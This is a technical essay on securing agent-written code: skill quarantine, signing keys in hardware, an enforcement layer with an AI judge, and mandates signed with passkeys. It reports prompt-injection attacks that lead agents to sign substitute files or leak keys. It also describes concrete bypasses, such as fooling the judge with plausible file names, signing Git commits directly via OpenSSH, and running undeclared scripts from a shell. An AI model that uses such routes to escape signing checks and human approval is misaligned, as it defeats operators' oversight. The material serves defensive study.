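The security parameter $\lambda$ is roughly the length of the key. A negligible function of $\lambda$ shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in $\lambda$, so a moderately longer key makes forgery much less likely.

The search function skips any infected agent-written skill that lacks a valid curator signature. If the skill has one, the agent either forged it, which has negligible probability, or copied it from an approved entry whose record is byte-for-byte identical. If the signature was copied, the log points to the approved entry's location, so the search function returns that entry and ignores the copy in quarantine. The probability of retrieving any infected agent-written skill is therefore negligible, even when summed over all the skills in the library.

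An identical copy of an approved skill matters little in practice, because it can be infected only if the curator has already approved an infected original.

### When the curator signs the wrong thing

Unforgeability does not protect against a curator who signs an infected skill. The attacker in the unforgeability game may request signatures on any message, and those signatures do not count as forgeries. If the agent submits the infected date helper and the curator signs it, the signature is cryptographically valid. The theorem rules this out only by assuming that the agent cannot induce the curator to sign.

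Keeping the agent away from the key is easier than keeping the curator from being induced to sign harmful code. The curator can store the key on another machine, but preventing inducement depends on how the curator decides what to sign. A program that signs every skill that passes its tests will sign an infected skill that passes them. A language model acting as curator might be misled by text in the submitted code, just as the agent was when it wrote the skill. Human reviewers who rely on the agent's summary can miss harmful code that the agent copied without recognising it, because the summary will leave it out.

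Attackers have exploited this weakness in ordinary software without breaking a signature scheme. Enyedi (2026), in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, recounts how intruders entered the build system of the software company SolarWinds and inserted malicious code into an update. The company signed the update with its genuine certificate, and about 18,000 organisations downloaded it. A contributor to XZ Utils, a widely used compression library, spent years winning the maintainers' trust, gained the right to change the code and added a backdoor. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages depended on the library.

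Read literally, the theorem's assumptions also exclude every good skill an agent writes. The date helper would stay in quarantine for as long as the guarantee applied. The conclusion then follows almost directly from the premises, since a skill that nobody can retrieve cannot spread. The theorem is still useful as a list of what a designer has to get right, and it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. But a library that never admits the agent's own work loses most of the benefit of having the agent write skills. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that quarantine limits the agent's ability to improve itself.

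They therefore mention a practical variant in which the curator reviews quarantined skills and promotes the good ones to the indexed level. The guarantee then no longer holds, and security depends on the curator's error rate, which they do not analyse. If the curator wrongly promotes an infected helper, other agents can retrieve and copy it, although their copies would have to pass review too.

The scanner results suggest that automated review alone would let many infected skills through. Human review might catch more, but if an agent writes one skill per task, as in the experiment, the curator would have up to 153 skills to read in each round, which makes approval fatigue likely. For some skills, reading the code won't be enough. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends weighing failures, refusals and corrections as well as successes before promotion. For the date helper, the curator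 would want to see the supplier files it had misread, and testing before admission could reveal others it misreads.

### What quarantine leaves open

Quarantine stops malicious code from spreading from one agent-written skill to the next, but it doesn't prevent the first infection. If a malicious skill gets into the indexed level, agents can retrieve and copy it in every round until someone removes it. Their copies go into quarantine, so the infection rate stays above zero but doesn't compound.

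A copy can also do harm before it is quarantined. Wu and colleagues tested a filter that rejected infected skills when agents tried to save them. It kept every infected skill out of the library, but the harmful code still ran in 49 of the 153 tasks because the agents had run their new tools before saving them. Quarantine also acts when a skill is saved, so it would presumably miss this harm too. Preventing it requires limiting what the agent's code can reach while it runs.

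*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* adds that the gate does not repair existing infected copies. A company that already has a skill library when it adopts quarantine would have to review every skill before signing it, or start with an empty indexed level.

### A cheaper defence

Wu and colleagues also tested a defence that needs neither a curator nor a key. They added a short note to the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives the model. The note tells the agent to treat instructions inside retrieved code as untrusted and to copy only what the task needs. This lowers the copy rate $c$ in the formula, while quarantine lowers the retrieval count $q$.

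In the main experiment, the note cut infection rates from 20.3–41.8% to at most 1.8%, and none of the harmful code ran. The highest rate with the note in any test was 6.7%, or one task out of 15 for one model. The rate stayed low over five rounds. Attacks rewritten to get around the note reached at most 1.3%. The specific instruction not to copy was essential. Two vaguer notes that only urged caution left DeepSeek's rate at 30.1% and 31.4%.

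The drawbacks appear to be small, though the evidence for this is weaker. The share of tasks in which the agent submitted a solution within its 15 steps did not fall significantly for any model, but *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* notes that this measure doesn't show whether the solutions were correct. The agents also copied less from harmless skills, by up to 11.7 percentage points, which is a drawback because the purpose of a library is to reuse good code.

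The note is worth adding for an operator who has no trusted curator. It also reduces first infections, which quarantine does not. But it works only if the model follows it, and Wu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew its exact wording and tuned the planted skills against it. Since the note acts when the agent reads a skill and quarantine acts when the agent saves one, an operator could use both.

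### Certificates for an agent's whole set of tools

A curator of a skill library makes a separate decision about each skill. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes signing the agent's complete set of tools instead. A person or organisation issues the agent a certificate that names its model and includes a hash of its tool list. For each tool $i$, the list gives an identifier, a version, a hash $h_i$ of the code and the permissions $P_i$:

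$$H_{\text{cert}} = H\big(\{(\mathit{id}_i, \mathit{ver}_i, h_i, P_i)\}_{i=1}^{n}\big).$$

Whenever the agent asks to use a credential, such as a password for the billing database, a verifier recomputes the hash from the agent's current tools. It grants access only if the result equals $H_{\text{cert}}$. Changes to the agent's conversation or memory don't affect the hash. But if the agent adds the date helper to its tools, the hashes no longer match, and the agent loses access until someone issues a new certificate.

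Because this check reacts to any change, it would detect an infected helper that every scanner had missed, but it would react the same way to a harmless one. The issuer would still have to find out whether the new tool is safe, so reissuing the certificate involves the same judgement as promoting a skill from quarantine. During the wait, an agent with a quarantined helper can continue its other work without it, but an agent with a void certificate cannot use any credential that the certificate protects.

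Zhou ran a prototype with several agents making real calls to Claude. It detected all seven staged attacks, including an undeclared tool and a tool whose code had changed, and raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs. The checks and record-keeping added about 10 milliseconds to runs that took about a minute. The system was built to detect these kinds of attack, so the test shows that the mechanism works, but not how it would perform against an attacker trying to evade it.

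One way round is already clear. Coding agents usually have a shell, a tool that can run any command. An agent with a shell can save the date helper as an ordinary script and run it without listing it as a tool, which leaves the hash unchanged. Zhou acknowledges that for shells and other tools that execute code, the certificate records that the agent has the tool but puts no limit on what it does with it. Such tools therefore need a sandbox or monitoring as well. The binding is also weaker for closed-source tools, because the hash covers only their public description and the provider can change the code behind it.

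Frequent changes also make human review harder. For an agent with ten tools that each change weekly, Zhou estimates 520 certificate operations a year and calls the burden negligible, since each takes less than 100 microseconds. That figure counts only computing time, not the time a person needs to review a change. To reduce the number of operations, Zhou suggests certificates that accept a range of tool versions or renew automatically. Both would save work, but some new code would take effect without anyone deciding to allow it, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a person or organisation authorise every change. The design also assumes that attackers have not compromised the issuers, much as the quarantine theorem assumes an incorruptible curator.

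*INTERSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids reissuing the agent's identity for every new skill. Each skill has its own credential, which its distributor signs and which names the one agent that may present it. A verifier also checks that the skill needs no permissions beyond a limit set in the agent's identity card, so the card can stay the same as long as new skills remain within that limit. However, the design treats a skill's author as its distributor. The agent that wrote the date helper would therefore again sign its own work, unless its operator or a curator took over the distributor's role. The paper describes an architecture and reports no measurements.

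### Repositories that people certify

Enyedi extends the curator's role from one company's library to a public catalogue of reusable modules. A module would pass through four stages before agents could use it:

1. Automated checks examine its dependencies, its declared interface and the records of how it was built, and confirm that others can reproduce the build.
2. Human auditors read the sensitive parts of the code and consider how someone could abuse it.
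3. The repository runs the module in a sandbox to see how it behaves in typical configurations.
4. The repository publishes the module with an assurance level that indicates how thorough the review was.

Agents could choose only from this catalogue. In the billing job, the agent would look for a certified date parser before writing its own. Agents would copy unreviewed code less often, and one careful review could serve thousands of users, but a mistake would reach just as many, as it did with XZ Utils. Enyedi therefore requires several reviewers to approve each module, so that an attacker who wins over one reviewer cannot get a module certified. The extra approvals will help less if all the reviewers rely on the same scanner or summary.

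The main obstacle is the supply of reviewers. Enyedi points to Azure Verified Modules, Microsoft's collection of templates for setting up cloud services, as evidence that a large organisation can maintain strict standards. But those modules cover one field, and Microsoft's engineers support them. Enyedi leaves open how human certification could scale to thousands of modules and which decisions could safely be left to automated checks. The proposal has not been tested, so there are no figures for its cost or how many bad modules would get through.

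Even a complete catalogue would not cover the code an agent writes for one particular program, such as the repair to the billing program or the code that connects a certified date parser to the supplier's files. For such code, Enyedi recommends strongly typed programming languages, whose compilers reject many mismatches between modules before the program runs. A compiler could catch an agent passing a number where the parser expects text. It would not catch the parser reading 03/04/2026 as 4 March when the supplier meant 3 April, because both are valid dates.

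## When the key sits in hardware and the agent asks for signatures

A curator's key stored in an ordinary file is as easy to copy as an agent's. A hardware device can prevent copying, but it cannot detect when a request comes from a misled agent, so something else has to decide which requests to grant.

### Keys that software cannot read

A hardware security module (HSM) is a dedicated device for storing and using keys, often in a data centre. A smart card does a similar job for one person. Many computers also contain a trusted platform module (TPM), which Microsoft's *The Trusted Platform Module (TPM)* describes as a low-cost cryptographic processor that does many of the same things.

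Programs commonly use these devices through an interface called PKCS #11. The device generates the key pair internally. A program then opens a session, logs in (usually with a PIN), and receives a handle, a number that refers to the private key $sk$ during that session but contains no part of it. To get the date helper signed, the program sends the handle and the helper's digest $H(m)$. The device computes $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, H(m))$ and returns $\sigma$, while $sk$ stays inside.

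Some of the protection depends on settings. If the owner marks a key as non-extractable, its secret parts cannot leave the device in readable form, according to Cryptsoft's *Private Key Objects*. Another setting requires the PIN for every signature, but it is off by default, so a program that has logged in once can usually keep requesting signatures.

The PKCS #11 interface alone doesn't show that a key is in hardware. OASIS's *PKCS #11 Cryptographic Token Interface Usage Guide Version 2.40* (2014) says that the "device" may be a program running on a server. It also warns that an attacker who replaces the library connecting a program to the device could capture the PIN. The attacker could then log in and use the key without having the key itself.

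### The rule for public software

Companies that publish signed software already have to use such hardware. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026) bind the authorities that issue publicly trusted certificates. Under these rules, a publisher has had to generate, store and use its code-signing key in a certified hardware module since 1 June 2023. The publisher can own the module, rent one in the cloud or use a signing service that has one. A cloud customer must log all access to the key, and a signing service must require either multi-factor authentication or server-to-server authentication before it signs.

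With authentication between servers, a program can authorise a signature with nobody present, so a company could let an agent request signatures from a publicly trusted key and still satisfy the storage rule. The requirements don't cover certificates that a company issues for internal use only, so a company that signs the date helper for its own agents may keep the key in a file. They also don't cover SSH keys like the one Lee's agents use for commits, because those keys don't need a code-signing certificate.

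Storing a signing key in hardware did not prevent its misuse at Adobe in 2012. Esler (2012), in *Adobe certification revocation for October 4th*, quotes the company's statement that intruders had taken over a build server and used it to get malicious programs signed. The key never left Adobe's hardware security module (HSM). The server could only request signatures from the key system, and the intruders did so "via the standard protocol used for valid Adobe software".

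A dishonest key holder is harder still to guard against, because where a key is stored makes no difference if its holder is willing to sign malware. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a criminal service that signed customers' malicious files with certificates it controlled.

### Why the device can't tell a good request from a bad one

An agent with access to an HSM is in much the same position as Adobe's build server, except that an attacker may not have to break in, because text in a document the agent reads may be enough to obtain a signature. This is the confused-deputy problem, whose name comes from a much older accident.

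Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in the system directory where it kept usage statistics, and that directory held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

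Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler had the user's permission to write the debugging file and its own permission to write the statistics, but it could not indicate to the operating system which permission it was using. An agent that signs files has a similar weakness. The operator authorizes it to sign, but whoever wrote an email it has just read may have chosen the file. The device receives only a valid session and a digest, so it cannot detect who made that choice.

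Hardy's preferred remedy is a capability, an object that identifies one file and grants permission to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing records would have had no capability for them to give. For signing, the equivalent is permission to sign one specific piece of content. Sambrook and Sovio build something close to this.

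### Five layers in front of the key

Sambrook and Sovio treat the agent as untrusted. They put an enforcement program between it and the keystore, the device that holds the key. The agent reaches this program through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The agent can list keys, read files, fetch web pages and request signatures. Only the operator's software can start a session, register approved content or release a request awaiting approval, and the agent doesn't see the tools for these actions.

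A request passes through five layers:

1. **Identity.** The operator registers the agent and the keystore beforehand, along with a list of what the agent may do. An unregistered program cannot open a session.
2. **Session.** Each conversation gets a fresh secret and an encrypted token. The token records the agent's identity, its permitted actions, an expiry time, a limit on the number of signatures and the user's exact request. The request goes into the token before the agent reads any outside material, and the agent cannot alter it later.
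3. **Fixed rules.** The program checks that the action is on the list, that the agent has signatures left, and that the content matches any hash the operator registered in advance. It also checks whether the session contains material from outside sources, such as web pages.
4. **AI judge.** A small language model compares the requested signature with what the user asked for, and answers "approve", "block" or "unsure". Unless the judge blocks the request, the program sends it to a person if the judge is unsure, if the session contains outside material or if the operator registered no hash.
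5. **Hardware.** Requests that clear the other four layers reach the device, which signs and returns the signature.

Sambrook and Sovio tested the session layer separately, without a language model. They tried four attacks 20 times each: reusing an old handshake, tampering with a token, replacing the user's request and exceeding the signature limit. All 80 attempts failed.

The most important check is the hash comparison in the third layer, known as a payload commitment. Before the agent starts work, the operator's software takes the approved content $m$ and registers

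$$c = H(m).$$

When the agent later asks for a signature on some content $m'$, the program forwards the request only if

$$H(m') = c.$$

A match means that $m'$ is the approved content. The check takes less than a millisecond and doesn't depend on what the agent read or why it made the request. Each new commitment replaces the previous one. If the program kept a list of approved hashes instead, a misled agent could get an earlier document signed in place of the current one.

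### An approved patch and a fix nobody has written yet

Sambrook and Sovio illustrate the design with two cases, and both fit the date-parsing job. In the first, a developer has read and approved an exact patch to the billing program and asks the agent only to apply and commit it. The operator's software can compute the hash in advance from the commit message and the state of the files after the patch. If text in a supplier's file leads the agent to add a line that leaks credentials, the hash changes and the signing program refuses to sign.

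The check also rejects some harmless differences. The hash covers every file in the project, so a colleague's unrelated change would cause a mismatch if it reached the agent's copy before the commit. The agent must also use the agreed commit message word for word.

In the other case, the developer asks the agent to find the bug and fix it. The fix doesn't exist when the agent starts, so there is nothing to hash, and the program has to ask a person before signing. The same is true of the date helper, which the agent writes during the task. The AI judge is little help here because it receives only the user's request, any warning about outside material and a few facts about the signature, such as the file's name, size and part of its hash. Without the code, it can't detect that the repair still reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March.

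Self-authored code therefore starts in the second case, where the protection is weaker. The hash check doesn't depend on who wrote the patch, so the code can move to the first case, but only after somebody reviews it. The commitment then guarantees that the signed version is the one the developer approved, which is useful if the agent handles untrusted files between the review and the commit.

Sambrook and Sovio compare their five-layer design with a simpler one that keeps the key in hardware and requires a person to approve every signature. The extra layers help when the operator can register a hash, because the agent can then usually get its signature without interrupting anyone. Without a hash, they concede, a person has to approve every legitimate request, and the only gain is that the judge may block some obvious attacks first. The five layers therefore offer little more than the simpler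 design for code the agent has just written.

### Hardware stopped theft but not misuse

The main experiment used three open-weight models: gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Sambrook and Sovio gave each agent an ordinary task, such as reading a contract and signing it, and planted an instruction in the material it read. The instruction was to sign a different file, to sign an extra file before starting the task, or to read out a private key. Each model faced all 12 combinations of task and attack four times, for 144 trials in all.

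The attacks succeeded in 26 of the 144 trials (18.1%) at baseline and in none with all five layers active. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with all five layers active has an upper bound of 2.6%.

The baseline figure combines two systems. In the 108 trials where the attacker wanted a signature, the researchers kept the keystore but switched off the other layers, and 18 attacks worked. In the 36 trials where the attacker wanted the key, they replaced the keystore with a folder containing a readable key file, and eight attacks worked. With the keystore in place, the agent had no key file to read, so none of the theft attempts succeeded. The comparison supports the paper's central claim that keeping a key in hardware stops an agent from giving it away but doesn't stop an attacker from getting the agent to use it.

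The baseline is a poor guide to how often agents fall for such attacks in practice, because all the models ran under a system prompt telling them to follow every instruction. The researchers also left a fourth model, Minimax-M27, out of the total because it gave in only once in 48 trials. Results differed among the other three as well. Qwen signed the wrong file in 11 of 24 trials but never revealed a key, while DeepSeek signed the wrong file once in 24 trials and revealed the key in six of 12.

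The protected result depends much less on the model, because the operator had registered a hash in every protected trial and a request to sign any other file was bound to fail. For the same reason, the experiment covers only the approved-patch case. The test files were also all documents rather than programs. Requests to sign commits go through the same checks, but the paper gives no separate attack results for them.

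The trials used SoftHSMv2, a program that imitates an HSM, instead of real hardware. This doesn't affect the results on misuse, because the checks happen before a request reaches the device, but it does limit the evidence on theft. The trials show that an agent can't read a key file that isn't there. The stronger claim, that even a privileged program couldn't find the key in memory, rests on the design of real devices. The software tests also passed on a physical TPM, but the researchers didn't repeat the attacks on it.

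Another test checked whether the layers let legitimate work through. With the layers active, the models completed all ten of the harmless signing tasks they attempted. Ten is a small number, and two of the tasks needed an approval that the test software gave automatically.

### The AI judge and the plausible file name

An attacker can also plant instructions in a tool's description, which the agent reads to learn what the tool does. Sambrook and Sovio wrote three such attacks for signing tools. Qwen resisted all of them, but gpt-oss and DeepSeek nearly always signed the wrong file. The researchers then varied which protection was active.

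| Protection | Attack success without it (gpt-oss / DeepSeek) | Attack success with it | What stopped the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered hash | 100% / 88.9% | 0% / 0% | The hashes did not match |
| No hash, so a person must approve | 86.7% / 100% | 0% / 0% | Nobody approved the request in time |
| Judge alone, substitute file with an unrelated name | 90.0% / 90.0% | 0% / 0% | The judge blocked it |
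| Judge alone, substitute file with a plausible name | 76.7% / 73.3% | 80.0% / 66.7% | Nothing |

Each percentage in the first row comes from nine trials and each of the others from 30.

The judge did well when the user had asked for a signature on a particular contract and the substitute had an unrelated name. When the name suggested a later version of the contract, the judge blocked none of the 60 trials. The small differences between the two columns in the last row could be due to chance. The judge was just as ineffective when the user's request named no file, because it had nothing to compare the name with.

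An earlier test had overstated how well the judge worked. The attack success rate fell from 78.3% to zero, but the substitute file's name contained the word "leak". The judge had instructions to reject names with such words, so a simple word filter would have done as well.

Sambrook and Sovio conclude that no guarantee should rest on the judge. They keep it because it can block clumsy attacks before a person has to review them. It adds about a second to each request, and they say an operator who wants only fixed rules can remove it. In the trials without a hash, the judge approved all 264 signing requests, and only the need for a person's approval stopped the attacks.

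### Nobody was there to approve

No person took part in the approval step, however. In the attack trials, approval requests went unanswered until they timed out, and the program treated a timeout as a refusal. In the harmless tasks that needed approval, the test software approved every request. The test setup therefore in effect determined the right answer in advance, whereas a real operator has to work out which requests to approve.

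The trials are good evidence that a request without a registered hash will reach the approval step, but they give no evidence about what happens next. A developer asked to sign a repair to the date parser might read every changed line and find the one that leaks credentials, or might see a familiar file name and approve. The judge approved every substitute with a plausible name, and a busy person who looks only at the name could make the same mistake.

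Approval fatigue is as much a risk here as for a curator with many skills to read. Sambrook and Sovio acknowledge that their prototype doesn't limit how many requests reach the operator, and leave a per-session cap to future work. Devices that require a touch or a fingerprint, as passkeys do, make it harder for software to fake an approval, but they don't ensure that the person has read the code.

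### How long a signature takes

Most of the delay comes from the judge and the chip. Without the judge, a signature took about 10 milliseconds with the software HSM and about 350 with the physical TPM. Adding the judge raised those times to about 1,069 and 1,409 milliseconds. These figures exclude the time spent running the agent's own model or waiting for a person to answer. A delay of about a second hardly matters for a commit that took an agent several minutes to write.

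Signing delays matter more when many agents share one key. With 20 agents signing at once through the software HSM, the average wait rose to only 168 milliseconds without the judge, but to 23.6 seconds with it, because a single copy of the judge handled the requests one at a time. The TPM did worst, with an average wait of 31 seconds even without the judge, and 67 of 100 requests failed, mostly because the agents' five-minute sessions ran out first. Sambrook and Sovio say the design is meant for occasional, valuable signatures. A company with a few agents committing code could probably use a TPM, but one that automatically signs every skill from a large group of agents would need faster hardware.

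### Ways around the checks

The device enforces only one of the five layers, the secrecy of the key. The other four run as ordinary software on the host computer, and Sambrook and Sovio exclude attacks on the operating system from their analysis. An attacker who controls the host could bypass the enforcement program and request signatures from the device directly, much as Adobe's intruders did. The prototype's log might not show this afterwards, because it has no protection against tampering.

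A coding agent may get around the checks without an attacker's help. Git can sign commits through PKCS #11 after a short change to its settings and those of the login program OpenSSH. Sambrook and Sovio present this as an advantage, because developers can keep their usual tools while the key stays in the device. But OpenSSH connects to the device directly, so a commit signed this way skips the first four layers. If the agent can run shell commands on that machine and the settings point to the key it normally uses through the enforcement program, an ordinary `git commit` will be signed without a hash check or a request for approval.

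This mistake is easy to make because most coding agents have a shell and commit with Git. The prototype's own commit signatures also don't yet work with Git. They cover the files and the message but not the timestamps or the link to the previous commit, which don't exist when the operator registers the hash. A developer who wants a signature that Git accepts may therefore take the direct route. Sambrook and Sovio say that people and agents must have separate keys, and that the OpenSSH settings should stay off any machine the agent can reach.

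The warning about outside material also has a gap. When the agent fetches a web page, the program marks the session, and the agent cannot remove the mark. But the mark doesn't carry over to files. If the agent could save text from the page to disk and read it in a later session, the text would look like the operator's own. The prototype avoids this by giving the agent no tool for writing files, but an agent that repairs a billing program needs one. The registered hash would still catch a substitution, and without a hash a person would still have to approve. But that person would get no warning that part of the new code came from an outside website.

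Separate keys also help show which agent signed what. Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, recommend giving each agent its own key in a cloud HSM and having it sign every change it makes to a database. Their example is a customer-service agent that issues refunds. The published demonstration uses an HMAC key instead of the HSM, so its program for checking signatures could also forge them.

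A customer might still trick the agent into signing a $10,000 refund on a $149 order. Saboo and Dong therefore add fixed rules outside the model, including a limit on the amount. The limit works for refunds because the order total sets an obvious maximum. No comparable number separates a good date helper from a bad one, so whoever reads the code has to decide whether it should be signed.

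## When the user holds the key

The developer who asked for the code is an obvious candidate to read it and decide whether to sign it. If that developer also holds the signing key, a valid signature can be traced to a person who can answer for the code. The developer can use the key in three ways, which require very different amounts of attention.

With per-item signing, the developer approves each commit or skill separately, so the date-parsing job needs one signature for the repair and another for the helper. With a mandate, the developer signs in advance a statement of what the agent may do and until when, and a separate program then signs within those limits using its own keys. With re-signing, the agent finishes its work and the developer signs the result just before merging it.

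*git-sign* (mazen160, 2026) is a small tool that automates re-signing for teams that require signatures but whose agents open pull requests with "Unverified" commits. It replaces all the commits on the agent's branch with one new commit, signed with the developer's own key. A single command can fetch a pull request by its number, sign it and merge it, and an option skips the confirmation prompt. A developer can therefore sign code without opening it. The agent's commit messages, including any line that names the agent, also disappear from the merged history unless the developer adds that information to the new message. The tool appears to have few users, but developers can do the same by hand with ordinary Git commands.

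### A name to answer for the code

A user's signature is mathematically the same as any other key holder's, but it also means that a named person accepts responsibility. This matters most when something goes wrong.

The Linux kernel project allows only people to certify code. Contributors add a Signed-off-by line to each change to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* states that "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags" because only a person can legally make this certification. The person who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code, check the licensing, add their own line and take full responsibility. An agent may find a bug, write and test a fix, and commit it without the line, but it must never send anything to the maintainers itself.

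The rule came out of the kernel's 2025 Maintainers Summit and shipped with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Sasha Levin, the developer who had pushed for it, promised to write it down but not to enforce it. Enforcement would be hard because a Signed-off-by line is plain text that an agent can type as easily as a person can. A digital signature on the commit would tie the line to the developer's key but would not show that the developer had read the code. Someone who expects to answer for a faulty date parser has a reason to read it first, but the effect of this plausible incentive has not been measured.

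The kernel also asks contributors to disclose AI help in a separate Assisted-by line. Until July 2026, this line named the agent and the model version. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* shortened it to "Assisted-by: LLM" and left the person's name in place, arguing that model names gave companies free advertising and gave readers little information.

Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* reports that Fedora, a Linux distribution, likewise treats the contributor as the author and as fully accountable. It also describes a bug in the code editor VS Code that credited GitHub Copilot as co-author even on commits by people who had turned AI features off. Anyone who signed such a commit vouched for the false credit along with the code.

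### A mandate signed with a passkey

Per-item signing and re-signing both require the developer to be present for each signature. Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, a design from November 2026, uses a mandate so that routine work can continue while the developer is away. Ganesan has not built a full version and reports no measurements of its speed, its security or how well people can use it.

The design starts from passkeys, which many people now use in place of passwords. A passkey is a key pair that a phone or computer creates for one service. To log the owner in, the device signs a fresh random challenge after the owner touches a sensor or enters a PIN. An agent can't supply that gesture, so Ganesan leaves the passkey with the person and adds a background program, the authenticator, which holds other keys on the agent's behalf. The model can't access any of the four keys.

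| Key | Holder | Purpose | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver key | The user's passkey device | Signs mandates and approves risky actions | Long |
| Authenticator identity key | The authenticator's secure hardware | Identifies the authenticator | As long as the device or cloud environment |
| Agent credential key | The same hardware, with a separate key for each agent and service | Shows a service which agent is acting | On a local machine, until the mandate expires or someone revokes the key; in the cloud, one task |
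| Evidence key | The same hardware, apart from the credential keys | Signs the record of actions | Replaced periodically |

The mandate lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take there, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. It also identifies the agent's credential key and states whether the agent may pass part of its authority to another agent. The user sees a plain-language version and signs with the passkey. Leaving out some technical data that every passkey signature also covers, this gives

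$$\sigma_{\text{mandate}} = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_U, H(\text{mandate})),$$

where $sk_U$ is the user's private key. The hash of the mandate takes the place of the random challenge, so existing passkey devices would work unchanged. For the billing job, the mandate might let the agent push to one branch of the repository until Friday and require approval before it publishes a package.

When the agent tries to push its repair, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs a record of the action with the agent's credential key. The record includes the mandate's hash, the service's challenge and a counter that must rise every time. If the counter doesn't rise, someone may have cloned the key. The software that runs the agent takes the service's address from the live connection, so text that misleads the model cannot redirect the signature to another site.

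Publishing needs an extra step, known as step-up approval. The authenticator sends a summary of the action to the user's phone, and the passkey signs

$$\sigma_{\text{action}} = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_U, H(\text{action record})).$$

This approval covers a single action and cannot be reused. It works the same way whether the agent runs on the user's laptop or a remote server.

A service also needs to find out how well the authenticator protects its keys. Ganesan defines four assurance levels for this:

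- AL0: the keys are in ordinary software.
- AL1: the operating system's key store protects them without isolated hardware, or the agent has only an identity from its cloud provider.
- AL2: dedicated hardware, such as a TPM, holds the keys, but the agent's software runs on the ordinary system.
- AL3: a sealed-off part of the processor holds the keys and isolates the agent's code too, and can show which software it started with.

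A company could then require AL2 and a person's approval for every published package. The levels measure how well the system protects keys and, at AL3, isolates the agent. They do not measure the quality of the code.

The mandate is similarly limited because it permits a kind of action, such as a push to one branch, whatever the pushed code contains. If a supplier's file leads the agent to add a line that leaks credentials, the mandate still allows the agent to push that line to the permitted branch. Ganesan acknowledges that a misled agent could misuse the services its mandate allows.

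For package publishing, the design relies on the person to catch such misuse. Ganesan predicts that the design would have blocked the Shai-Hulud worm, which stole developers' credentials and republished itself inside their packages, because each publication would have needed approval. That prediction holds if the worm's request surprises the developer, but it is weaker if the request arrives among dozens of legitimate ones.

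### Identity standards are still drafts

The design would also require services to recognise agents' keys and mandates, and the standards for this are unfinished. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviewed the field in April and found no standard that covered an agent's identity from registration to accountability.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has several competing or complementary drafts. AIMS combines existing login and authorisation standards and treats agents much like other automated programs. In April its security sections were still placeholders. By November it was a working group document, though still in progress, according to Ganesan, who notes that it does not tie an agent's keys to a device or to a person's passkey. Another draft, AAuth, gives each agent its own key and requires the agent to sign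 every request. A third would let a key in a TPM work only while a verified user is present.

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence at NIST, the US standards agency, has a project on software and AI agent identity. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the center had published a concept paper with five areas of focus but no guidance on implementation. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, has set up working groups on agent authentication and on agents that make purchases. These efforts mainly concern which agent is acting and on whose behalf.

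### Approving without reading

Coding agents already ask their users for permission many times a day, so there is good evidence about how people respond. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

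The decline fits approval fatigue, but it may also arise because testers who click quickly are more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer at work, so the absolute rates may be too pessimistic. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most prompts with an automated check. But the command was short and plainly dangerous, and a faulty line within a long change should be harder to notice.

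In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is consistent with the experiment but is weaker evidence because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Developers describe the same habit in themselves. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and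 how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

These studies measured permission to act, not digital signatures. But a request to sign the date helper would probably look like another permission prompt, and a user who approved it carelessly would leave a lasting signature in their name.

### Three valid approvals at Bybit

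Even an attentive user can sign something other than what the screen shows. The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost roughly $1.5 billion this way on or about 21 February 2025. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

The Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), reprinted from The New York Times, reports that Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives all had to approve what looked like a routine transfer between the company's accounts. The attackers had already broken into the systems of Safe, the company whose software Bybit used for these approvals. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) describes how the attackers changed what the signers saw. The screen showed the intended destination, but the executives' signatures gave the thieves control of the account.

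The attackers didn't need to copy anyone's key or forge a signature. Requiring several approvals didn't help, because all the signers relied on the same altered display. Zhou's key was in a hardware wallet, a small device with its own screen, which received different data from what the web page showed. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that he later said he had not checked the device's screen before signing.

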